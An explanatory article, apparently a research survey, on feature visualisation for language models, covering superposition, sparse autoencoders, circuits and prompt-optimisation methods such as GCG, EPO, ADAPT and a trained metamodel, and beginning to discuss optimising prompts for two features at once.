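# Optimising prompts for several features at once to explain circuits in language models

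## What are features, circuits and feature visualisation?

Feature visualisation shows what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks a target inside the network, such as a single neuron, and uses numerical optimisation to construct an input that makes the target as active as possible. Researchers developed the technique mainly for image classifiers, where the results are pictures of curves, fur or animal faces. For a language model the result is a prompt, a short string of text, and researchers have so far produced such prompts almost entirely for one target at a time. But a network's behaviour comes from many parts interacting, and researchers call a group of parts that together produce some behaviour a circuit. They don't yet know whether optimised prompts can help explain circuits.

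### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a probability for every possible next token. The model begins by looking up a vector for each token of the prompt in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each vocabulary entry.

Most current language models are transformers: they pass these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. As Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attention moves information between token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector, one per token position, called the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the vector at position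 $t$ changes across layer $\ell$ like this:

$$x_t^{\ell+1} = x_t^{\ell} + \text{attention}_t^{\ell} + \text{MLP}_t^{\ell}$$

Later layers receive everything through this vector, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), a paper on optimising prompts for single features, gives this reason for choosing its targets from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with 26 layers. In models of this kind, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at each token can therefore reflect only that token and those before it, so the last token's vector is the only one that can reflect the whole sentence.

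### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each neuron in an MLP produces one number per token, and it would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing. Mostly they don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. The term for such a neuron is polysemantic. In large language models, according to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*, neurons that match one clean feature seem to be the rare case. (A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations.)

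Their explanation is superposition: a network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature a direction of its own and lets the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in a space of two dimensions, and such a case is small enough to work through by hand. Place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

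$$\text{red}=(1,\,0),\quad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

We measure how much of a colour is present by taking the dot product with that colour's direction and setting any negative result to zero. If only red is present, its dot product is 1 and the other two are −½, which become zero, so all three measurements are correct. If red and green are both present, each measures ½, half its true strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every colour measures zero. The scheme works only when few features are active at once, a condition called sparsity. The first neuron (the first coordinate) takes the value 1 for red and −½ for both green and blue, so its value depends on all three colours.

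Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlaps are much smaller than in this example. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on synthetic data, in one case with five features and two dimensions, while varying the sparsity. They found that superposition does arise and that it sets in abruptly. It is less certain how far these results apply to full-size language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, treats superposition as a hypothesis and notes that research on it often uses simplified models.

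### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, then someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In equations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

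The input $x$ is the residual stream vector at one token, a vector of $n$ numbers. The encoder (left) turns it into $f(x)$, a vector of $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero, and the decoder (right) uses the rest to build $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$, and a sparsity penalty keeps most of $f(x)$ at zero. Each of the $M$ entries is called a latent. Cardoso and colleagues used the SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.

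For a single latent $i$ at token $t$ the encoder comes down to one line, where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_i$ the matching entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$:

$$f_i(x_t) = \sigma(w_i \cdot x_t + b_i)$$

This number is the latent's activation at that token, the amount of latent $i$'s decoder direction that the SAE uses to rebuild the residual stream there. It is zero at most tokens. It is not a probability, and a value of 40 means little by itself because the highest values differ a lot between latents and between layers. The activation depends on all the text up to and including that token, because $x_t$ does. Some latents are active at a single word, while others, such as the French-text latent mentioned in *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), can be active across a whole paragraph.

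A latent is only a stand-in for a feature. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries, and it contains no term for whether an entry means anything to a human reader. In practice many do, and Cardoso and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAE latents corresponded to single input features better than neurons did. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, still call these methods "an imperfect way of identifying features". (They also use the word "feature" for the dictionary entries themselves, as much of the literature does.)

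### Circuits

A circuit is a set of features or components together with the causal connections through which they produce a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found groups of latents for Dallas, for Texas, for the idea of a capital, and for producing the word "Austin". The Dallas latents increase the activity of the Texas latents, and the Texas and capital latents together promote "Austin". These latents came from a transcoder, a network like an SAE that imitates what an MLP layer computes. Transcoders let researchers trace connections between latents in different layers.

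Labelling one latent "Texas" and another "say Austin" is consistent with both the two-step explanation and a model that has memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin, where the Texas latents become active but don't affect the answer. To tell these apart, one has to change the Texas latents and see whether the answer changes too. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas latents with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". They also found a direct shortcut alongside the two-step route, so both explanations are partly true in this case.

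An account of a circuit therefore has to state which features affect which others, whether they raise or lower their activation, and roughly by how much. It also has to label the features, because readers can't understand a diagram connecting latent 4,101 to latent 9,276 without knowing what each one represents.

### Two ways to find what a feature responds to

Most labels come from dataset search. A researcher runs the model over a large corpus, records the target's activation at every token, and keeps the passages where it was highest. One run can serve thousands of latents, which spreads the computation across them. The results are real text, and they are varied. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization* that a dataset has examples across the whole range of activation, whereas optimisation generally produces one extreme case.

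Dataset search can only return text that the corpus contains. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example from a small network trained on image captions. One neuron helped to predict the word "race". The five-word passage from the corpus that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. An optimised five-word input reached 13.32, and it mixed words about horses with a word for motorcycles. Someone who saw only the corpus result would have concluded that the neuron was specific to horse racing.

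Feature visualisation replaces the search through a corpus with an optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_i(x)$$

where $x$ now stands for the whole input, an image or a prompt, and $f_i(x)$ for the activation that it produces in the target. (The vocabulary is treacherous here: Lindsey and colleagues use "feature visualization" for a display of dataset examples, with no optimisation involved.) Cardoso and colleagues claim four advantages for the approach. It gets around the limits of the corpus, which is typically smaller than the data the model was trained on. It can separate properties that happen to go together in the corpus, such as a topic and the language in which people write about it. It is versatile, because a researcher can put any formula in place of $f_i$. And it has what they call causal grounding, since the constructed input actually causes the activation, while methods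 that rely on correlation can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

The race neuron supports the claim about corpus limits, at least for a small model. The causal claim is correct but narrow. An optimised prompt shows that a particular text produces a particular activation, but not which tokens were responsible. It also doesn't show how the activation affects later layers, which is half of what an account of a circuit has to cover. Cardoso and colleagues also argue that dataset search becomes computationally prohibitive for circuits or collections of latents. That seems too strong for latents that all belong to existing SAEs, because one pass over a corpus that stores every nonzero activation can serve any combination of them. The argument is stronger for a new direction whose activations no one has computed over a corpus.

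Optimised inputs can also mislead. Olah and colleagues describe an image neuron whose optimised picture showed eyes and downward-curving edges, suggesting that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several pictures at once and added a term to make them differ, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Dataset examples, including a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur, broadly confirmed that the neuron responded to fur.

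### Why gradient ascent works on images and not on text

An image is an array of numbers, and each number can change by a tiny amount. A researcher can start from random noise, compute the gradient of the target's activation with respect to every pixel, take a small step uphill, and repeat:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x f_i(x)$$

with $\eta$ as the size of the step. Even for images this is not quite enough. Olah and colleagues report that the plain procedure ends in high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly and looks like nothing, and that recognisable pictures require extra constraints, such as shifting or rotating the image slightly before each step.

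The procedure breaks down earlier with text. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can fade from green to red through all the shades between, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red". A gradient still exists, because looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector (a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary), and multiplication is differentiable. But an embedding moved slightly uphill is no longer the embedding of any token. When Poerner and colleagues optimised embeddings freely, the average cosine similarity between a result and the nearest real word was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Once they replaced each result with its nearest word, the activations were lower than those corpus search had found. Trying every prompt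 is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens.

Poerner and colleagues had more success with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which optimises a weighted mixture of words at each position and gradually sharpens the mixture until a single word dominates. On their small network, this beat corpus search. Bäuerle and Wexler then applied it to BERT, Google's 2018 transformer. It worked for some neurons but not others, and succeeded less often when they let the whole sentence change. In one failed run, the sharpening ruled out "hands", the most activating word for that position, before the run ended. More recent methods, including ADAPT, score only prompts made of real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest replacements to try.

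After a brief trial on pairs of latents at the end of their experiments, Cardoso and colleagues conclude that an extension to circuits "would prove fruitful", and leave it to future work. Their suggestion relies on the method being versatile enough to replace the formula for one latent with a formula that describes a circuit. But a single latent has an obvious quantity to maximise, its activation at a token, and a circuit does not. One could search for a prompt on which the Dallas, Texas and Austin latents are all highly active, but a plain list of Texan place names might score very well without the model using Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. So what should a prompt for a circuit maximise, and what would the highest-scoring prompt reveal about the connections between latents?

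## How is a prompt optimised for one feature, and how well does it work?

A latent has a separate activation at every token, so we must first choose a single value to optimise. Cardoso and colleagues use the activation at the last token, while Graham and colleagues use the highest activation anywhere in the prompt. We write either value as $f(s)$, where $s$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens.

The search methods then all run the same loop. They make altered copies of the current prompts, run the model on each copy to get its score, and keep the best. They differ in how they choose the alterations and in how many separate prompts they maintain at once, which matters a good deal.

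### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt allows about a million such changes, and scoring each one properly requires running the model on it. GCG therefore uses gradients to shortlist candidates.

Suppose position $j$ holds token $a$ and we are thinking of putting token $b$ there instead. Write $E_a$ and $E_b$ for the two embeddings and $\nabla_j f$ for the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $j$. The swap moves the embedding by $E_b - E_a$. If the score were a linear function of the embedding, it would change by exactly

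$$\Delta f = (E_b - E_a)\cdot\nabla_j f$$

The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at position $j$ is the list of products $E_b\cdot\nabla_j f$, one for each token $b$ in the vocabulary. A single backward pass computes these lists for every position, so we can estimate the effects of all million swaps with roughly the compute of one forward and one backward pass.

The score isn't linear, though, and a swap is not a small step. $E_b$ may lie a long way from $E_a$, and the slope measured at $a$ need not hold anywhere near $b$. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to decide which swaps are worth trying. As Cardoso and colleagues set it up, one round goes like this:

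1. Compute the estimates for the current prompt.
2. Pick a position at random, and draw replacements at random from the 512 tokens with the best estimates at that position.
3. Run the model on the 32 resulting candidates and keep the one with the highest activation.

They run 50 rounds on each of six prompts in parallel and report the best result.

When the target is a latent, GCG gets no useful gradient from a prompt that leaves the latent off, because the activation function $\sigma$ has zero gradient where its output is zero. The natural solution is to optimise the input to $\sigma$, which varies even when the latent is off. Graham and colleagues presumably did this, since some of their reported activations are negative.

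### Beam search

BEAST, which Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024, does not use gradients. It builds the prompt from left to right with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial texts and extends each by one token at every step. BEAST samples these tokens from the language model's own next-token predictions. Cardoso and colleagues kept 128 texts and tried 32 extensions of each, so they scored 4,096 candidates per step and needed ten steps for a ten-token prompt. BEAST is fast because it needs no backward pass and because the forward pass that scores a candidate also produces the predictions for extending it.

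Beam search is poorly suited to latents when only the activation at the last token counts, because every added token becomes the new last token. Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a latent that fires only on the token "foo". A search that can only append tokens will produce "foo foo foo", since any other ending scores zero. A better prompt might have a well-chosen context followed by a single "foo", but BEAST can't edit earlier tokens to improve the context.

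### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a term to the score to discourage this:

$$L_\lambda(s) = f(s) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j} -\log p(s_{j+1}\mid s_1,\dots,s_j)$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the prompt, and each term is the negative log of the probability that a language model assigns to the actual next token. Divided by $n$, the sum is the mean cross-entropy per token, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search trades for fluency.

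Two prompts found for one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, show how $\lambda$ affects the ranking. The readable prompt, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", produces an activation of 7.34 and has a cross-entropy of 3.48. The garbled prompt, which contains the string "Thedate*KKril%)" and ends in "example,", produces an activation of 10.16 and has a cross-entropy of 8.16. The garbled prompt scores higher with $\lambda = 0.1$ (9.34 against 6.99), while the readable one scores higher with $\lambda = 1$ (3.86 against 2.00). The ranking changes at $\lambda \approx 0.6$.

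That threshold applies only to this pair of prompts and this neuron. It would be ten times higher for a neuron with activations ten times as large, and there is no good way to know the right $\lambda$ in advance. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), the algorithm that Thompson and colleagues based on the formula, therefore uses eight values of $\lambda$ at once, from 0.1 to 10. It keeps a population of eight prompts. In each round, EPO uses GCG's method to make 32 altered copies of every prompt, then for each value of $\lambda$ keeps whichever of the 256 copies has the highest $L_\lambda$. GCG is the special case with one prompt and $\lambda = 0$.

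The result is a set of prompts that approximates the Pareto frontier between activation and fluency, meaning that no other known prompt is better than any of them on one measure without being worse on the other. The prompts range from natural text that activates the feature modestly to near-gibberish that activates it strongly.

The neuron in the example responds to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". It responds more strongly when a prompt combines several of these, as in "i.e. for example", which Thompson and colleagues did not find among dataset examples. They also found that this description holds only at high activations. Nearly every prompt that produces an activation above 5 has to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to about 5.

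The optimised prompt alone doesn't show which tokens matter, so the researchers tried 32 other tokens at each position in a finished prompt and recorded how far the activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 depended mainly on tokens near the end of its prompt, and one in layer 17 depended on earlier context.

### Two additions to EPO

EPO edits one token at a time, so it misses improvements that require changing several tokens together when each edit alone lowers the score. Graham and colleagues introduced two variants with ContextBench that periodically make larger changes. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o receives the current prompts, ranked by activation, every 50 rounds and writes new ones in natural language. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, it freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation and a random selection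 of the others, then has LLaDA rewrite the rest.

ContextBench contains 205 latents, 102 from Gemma Scope and the rest from a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because human text falls in that range and very low values often mean repetition. On the Gemma latents, EPO reached a higher activation than the best dataset examples in 95.9% of cases. It beat GPT-4o in 97.3%, even though GPT-4o was given the dataset examples and a description of the latent. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60.0% of latents (95% confidence interval 50.5 to 69.6). EPO-Assist beat it on 57.0% (47.4 to 66.3), but that interval includes 50%, so the advantage could be chance.

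The upper limit of 9 looks generous. Using Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues measured a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 on twelve-token pieces of ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat about 6 as the limit of normal text. The models and prompt lengths differ, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a person probably wouldn't write a prompt with a cross-entropy near 9.

The average activation ratios in ContextBench also need care, because for some latents the recorded corpus maximum evidently doesn't match what the researchers measured themselves. One dataset example has a ratio of 35, though none should exceed 1. The averages of 3.1 for EPO and 3.8 for EPO-Inpainting therefore may not mean that optimised prompts typically reach three or four times the highest activation in the corpus. The win rates are more reliable, because both prompts in a comparison are divided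 by the same maximum.

Individual cases are more informative than either figure. Neuronpedia is a public website with descriptions and dataset examples for SAE latents. Its description of one latent, which fires mostly on the number "1", was misleading. GPT-4o followed the description and got low activations, while the EPO methods found the number. For another latent, the dataset examples suggested that it fires on recent celebrities, but the EPO methods got higher activations with famous people from the past.

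### ADAPT

ADAPT combines beam search with token swaps, and most of its design is meant to stop the search from settling too early on one kind of prompt.

The optimisation begins with three beam searches, each from its own starting tokens. The searches can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end, which deals with the "foo foo foo" problem. The best prompts from the three searches form three groups.

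In each of the next 25 rounds, ADAPT alters the prompts using either GCG's gradient-guided swap or a logit-swap, with equal probability. A logit-swap replaces a token with one to which the language model assigns a high probability at that point. Logit-swaps need no backward pass, so ADAPT can carry 20 prompts into those rounds rather than 10.

Each group has two places reserved for its own best prompts. The remaining places go to the candidates that improved most on their group's previous best, and no group may take more than twice its share. A group that is behind can therefore stay in the search, and at the end the user has up to three independent prompts for the same latent.

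ADAPT also applies a fluency penalty, but delays it. The weight at round $r$ is

$$\lambda_r = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-c\,(r-r_0)}}$$

which stays close to zero early on, rises fastest at round $r_0$, and levels off at $\lambda_{\max}$, set to 3 in the experiments ($c$ controls how steep the rise is). Users can also set a cross-entropy below which there is no penalty at all.

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. They chose latents that varied in how often they were active, how many different tokens they responded to, and whether they were active on single tokens or over long passages. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, than EPO on 78.6% and than BEAST on 84.0%. Of the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers, but BEAST overtook it in the last ones. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents,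 which is consistent with a combination of the two doing well in all layers. A run took about 80 seconds on one Nvidia A40 GPU, so all 16,000 or so latents of a single layer would take about 15 days.

In this test, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. The results differ partly because ContextBench only accepted prompts within a set fluency range, and GCG produced none in that range for about a fifth of the latents. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations and ignored fluency. The other reason is that EPO had more attempts in ContextBench, while GCG had more in this test. Graham and colleagues ran GCG with a single prompt at a time against EPO's population of eight. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent prompts, and point out that EPO's population tends to collapse into small variations on one prompt, because variations of the same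 successful prompt can fill all eight places.

### Noisy gradients and local optima

The case for ADAPT's design rests on two sets of experiments that Cardoso and colleagues ran on GCG. (They did not test ADAPT with its parts removed one at a time, so it's unclear how much each part contributes.)

One set tested the gradient estimates. For 50 latents, they returned to prompts from earlier GCG runs and generated 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, along with 64 from the model's own predictions. Among GCG's swaps, those that raised the activation came almost evenly from all parts of the shortlist, whereas accurate estimates would have put most of them near the top. The top still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the estimates are noisy but occasionally identify a very good token. Among the swaps from the model's predictions, a surprising number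 of improvements had estimates near the bottom of the ranking, and most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting. A search that relied on gradients alone would almost never try them, which is a good reason to mix in logit-swaps.

The other problem is local optima, which are prompts that no single swap improves even though much better prompts exist. (The papers call them local minima because they minimise the negative of the activation.) Optimising for a latent is prone to this because some latents respond to very few inputs. If only one token in the vocabulary strongly activates a latent, most prompts give the optimiser no information about which token it is.

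To measure how much GCG's results vary between runs, Cardoso and colleagues took 50 latents from the last three layers, weighted towards ones on which GCG had performed poorly, and ran it three times from each of two starting prompts. The activations reached from the same starting prompt differed by a median of 0.20 times the corpus maximum. Starting from a prompt written by the language model led to higher activations than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. However, they had picked these two as the best and worst of six starting prompts, so the typical difference between starting prompts is probably smaller.

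The spread can be much wider than that. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron with different random starts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. This happened even though their version of EPO tries to escape local optima by discarding all but one prompt every 30 rounds and rebuilding the population from it. Below an activation of 5, this neuron responds to many things unrelated to examples, so someone who ran EPO once and got the 2.4 would very likely have mislabelled the neuron without being able to tell from the output. An optimised prompt from a single run is therefore weak evidence, and it should at least be compared with the corpus maximum.

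### Does the prompt need to be fluent?

EPO and ContextBench assume that fluent prompts are better for interpretation. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent prompts are more likely to resemble the inputs the model receives in use, reveal more about the underlying mechanism, and generalise better to other inputs. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency is needed when the target is a single latent. They argue that the target is already a specific internal quantity, so there is less need for extra constraints to ensure that the search addresses the right mechanism.

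They tested whether encouraging fluency helps the search by steering it away from isolated spikes of activation among gibberish. They added a constant fluency penalty to GCG, with $\lambda$ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher values gave lower activations across the whole set of latents, so a constant penalty hinders the search. They acknowledge that ADAPT differs because it delays the penalty.

Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to how interpretable raters found its prompts, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's with or without the penalty. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, assessed prompts for 60 latents from plain GCG, GCG with the fluency penalty ($\lambda = 1$), and ADAPT. They could see an explanation of each latent and its top dataset examples, and they rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern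 that matches the examples). For plain GCG, activation ratio and rating had a correlation of 0.645. Prompts that exceeded the corpus maximum were nearly always interpretable, whether or not they were gibberish.

In other words, a strong enough prompt is readable even when it isn't fluent. This result is useful, but three aspects of the test limit it as evidence against optimising for fluency. First, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ may have been too weak. Most of these latents came from the last three layers, where activations are largest. If a latent has an activation of 100, cutting the cross-entropy from 9 to 4 adds only 5 points to the score, so a gibberish prompt that activates the latent 6% more will score higher. Second, the raters saw no prompts from the stronger penalties. They also saw none from ADAPT without its own penalty, which rose to 3, so ADAPT's better ratings could come from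 the better search, the late push towards fluency, or both. Third, the scale gives its top mark to prompts that match the dataset examples, so a prompt that showed something true about the latent but absent from the corpus could get a 4 at best.

There is less evidence that fluent prompts give better explanations. Graham and colleagues had five people rate 80 texts, and the ratings agreed very closely with cross-entropy (a rank correlation of 0.94). This shows that cross-entropy is a good measure of fluency, but they did not test whether fluent prompts give better explanations. Thompson and colleagues remark that prompts were easier for people to understand when a larger model judged the fluency, but they give no measurements.

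For labelling a single latent, the best current evidence favours prioritising higher activation over fluency. It is still unclear whether fluent prompts reveal more about mechanisms. Fluency may matter more for circuits, where the aim is to learn how the model reaches an activation on the kind of text it normally processes.

### Training a model to write the prompts

Every method so far starts from scratch for each latent. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model, the Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM). It takes a direction in the residual stream as input and directly writes a text that should activate it.

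The MAEM is a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, with further training. To give it a direction $v$, they add $v$ to the copy's own residual stream at a placeholder token in an early layer, scaled to the size of the vector already there. The copy then generates text, and the original model, which stays unchanged, reads it. The score is

$$\text{score}(v,s) = \max_j \cos\big(v,\,h_j(s)\big)$$

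where $h_j(s)$ is the original model's residual stream vector at token $j$, taken at layer 42. A score of 1 would mean that at some token the residual stream points exactly along $v$.

The MAEM first learned from eight million pairs of directions and texts. Half of the directions were activations from web text, each paired with the text that produced it, and half were SAE directions, each paired with a top dataset example. Then, in reinforcement learning, the MAEM wrote eight texts for each direction, and training favoured those with higher scores. Only the last 16 tokens counted towards the score during training. There was no fluency term, apart from a very small penalty on length. The texts are still fluent, and a separate language model assigned them slightly higher probability, on average, than the web passages that the target activations came from. Because the MAEM began as a language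 model, it produces normal text by default and doesn't need to be pushed towards it as GCG does.

For an SAE latent, $v$ is the latent's encoder direction $w_i$, and the cosine is closely tied to the activation:

$$f_i = \sigma\big(\cos(w_i,h_j)\,\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert + b_i\big)$$

The activation also depends on the length of $h_j$, which doesn't affect the cosine, so the text with the best cosine may not have the highest activation.

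De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 latents from an SAE that they had not used in training. With eight texts per latent, at least one activated the latent 89% of the time, though this is a low bar because any value above the SAE's threshold counts. The best of the eight reached half the highest activation from a ten-million-token corpus 78% of the time and exceeded that maximum 31% of the time. For the rarest quarter of latents, the best of eight produced any activation only 62% of the time. On a much larger SAE with two million latents, which they judged to be narrower, the rate fell from 79% for the most frequently active quarter to 18% for the least. Failures were also common for latents related to lists and tables. The researchers conjecture that some features are hard for any method that works only from a direction.

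MAEM took 3.35 seconds per target to write 64 texts on an Nvidia H200 GPU. GCG took 274.5 seconds and EPO took 932, about 82 and 280 times as long. They also scored much lower. After the researchers subtracted the average activation from both vectors, GCG and EPO reached cosine similarities of about 0.39 and 0.40, compared with 0.81 for the best of eight MAEM texts.

This comparison does not show that search is obsolete for latents. Its 64 targets were whole activations from web text, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run GCG on the 512 latents. In an earlier run, with other features and an earlier version of the MAEM, GCG did better. Both searches had a single random start per target, the condition under which EPO's results varied widely on the "example" neuron, and the comparison did not include ADAPT. The timings also leave out the time needed to train the MAEM, which is worthwhile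 only for someone with many directions to examine in the same model.

Their figures also allow a rough comparison between GCG and dataset search. Scanning ten million tokens for 512 targets at once took a little under an hour, or 6.3 seconds per target. If scanning for one target takes about as long as scanning for 512, GCG is faster for up to about eleven targets, and the scan is faster for more than that.

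### High activation and narrow descriptions

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested how well MAEM texts work for labelling latents. They gave Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, 16 texts for a latent and had it write a description. The same model then used only that description to judge whether passages from a corpus would activate the latent. Descriptions based on MAEM texts were accurate about what they covered, but too narrow. With them, the model accepted 38% of the passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% for descriptions based on dataset examples. It rejected 99% of the non-activating passages, compared with 91%.

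One latent shows how this happens. Its dataset examples were sentences reporting scientific results, with verbs such as "identified", "detecting" and "found", and the resulting description covered research findings in general. The MAEM's top four texts were all variations on an analysis that identified dozens of known compounds. They activated the latent slightly more strongly than anything in the corpus (16.98 against 15.71), and the description based on them was about computational analyses of compounds.

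The test somewhat favours dataset search, because the passages to be judged came from a corpus, as the dataset examples did, and the dataset examples contained nearly twice as much text. Nobody ran the reverse test, with generated texts as the passages to recognise. But a gap of 33 percentage points is large, and a plausible cause is the objective, which rewards the single best text and has no term for variety. Picking 16 dissimilar texts out of the 64 available only raised the figure from 38% to 40%, so the 64 texts probably lacked variety.

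The same weakness should affect GCG, EPO and ADAPT, which also look for the highest activation, though no one has tested their prompts this way. In image models, Olah and colleagues countered it with a term that rewards the pictures for differing from each other. ADAPT takes a step in that direction by developing up to three prompts independently in separate groups, but its score doesn't reward them for being different. For now, optimised prompts work best alongside dataset examples. They can expose a wrong label, as with the latent for the number "1", but they are a poor basis for deciding how much a label should cover.

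The search methods have a practical advantage over the MAEM for optimising several features at once. In GCG, EPO and ADAPT, $f(s)$ can be a function of the activations of several latents, even from different layers. The MAEM takes a single direction at a single layer and would probably need to be retrained for a new kind of objective.

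## What happens when a prompt is optimised for two features?

The main reason to optimise a prompt for two latents at once is that a corpus may contain no text that activates both. Suppose two latents are each active on one token in 10,000. Suppose also that they are independent, so that activity in one makes the other neither more nor less likely. In a corpus of ten million tokens, the expected number of tokens on which both are active is

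$$10{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=0.1$$

Dataset search would most likely find nothing. A corpus a hundred times larger would contain about ten cases, which is still not many to pick the strongest from.

### How rare are joint activations?

If two latents are independent, the expected number of tokens on which they coincide is proportional to the product of their frequencies, so two latents that are each ten times as frequent coincide a hundred times as often. The frequencies of real latents vary by much more than a factor of ten. In GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia lists a marijuana latent at layer 10 that is active on 0.039% of tokens and a Wonder Woman latent at layer 7 that is active on 0.028%. If they were independent, they would coincide about once in ten million tokens.

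The numbers are higher in Gemma 2 2B. According to Neuronpedia, about 116 of the 16,384 latents in one layer-25 SAE are active at an average token, so the average latent is active on 0.7% of tokens. Two independent latents of that frequency would both be active on about 500 of every ten million tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents dense if they are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Two independent dense latents would both be active on at least 100,000 of every ten million tokens.

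These counts include every nonzero activation, however weak. If each latent is near its maximum on only 1% of the tokens where it is active, the expected number of tokens with both near their maximum is 0.05, compared with 500 where both are merely active. So even for fairly common latents, the corpus can lack examples where both activate strongly.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for most pairs of features. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most latents in SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B are independent, but a small fraction form clusters that are active together more often than chance predicts. Some latents in these clusters were easiest to interpret alongside the others. Joint explanations would be most useful for such latents, but the corpus already has plenty of examples of them active together.

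It also matters a great deal whether both latents have to be active on the same token. Take the two latents with a frequency of one in 10,000 again, and cut the corpus into passages of 128 tokens. If activations were scattered at random, about 13 passages would contain both latents somewhere, compared with 0.1 tokens that activate both. (Activations tend to bunch together within a passage, so the real number of passages would be lower.)

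### Two neurons in one image

Researchers optimised images for pairs of neurons before they turned to text. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. Olah and colleagues treat a layer's activations as a vector in a space where each neuron is one axis, so adding two neurons gives a new direction between their axes.

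They also made series of images that change gradually from one target to another. With $a$ and $b$ for the two activations, each image in a series maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b$$

for a different $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The midpoint, $\alpha=\tfrac12$, amounts to maximising the plain sum. To make neighbouring images line up, they added a term that encourages similar activations in the lower layers, and they let the images share part of their underlying parameters. The smooth transitions therefore come partly from these additions and can't be credited to the neurons alone.

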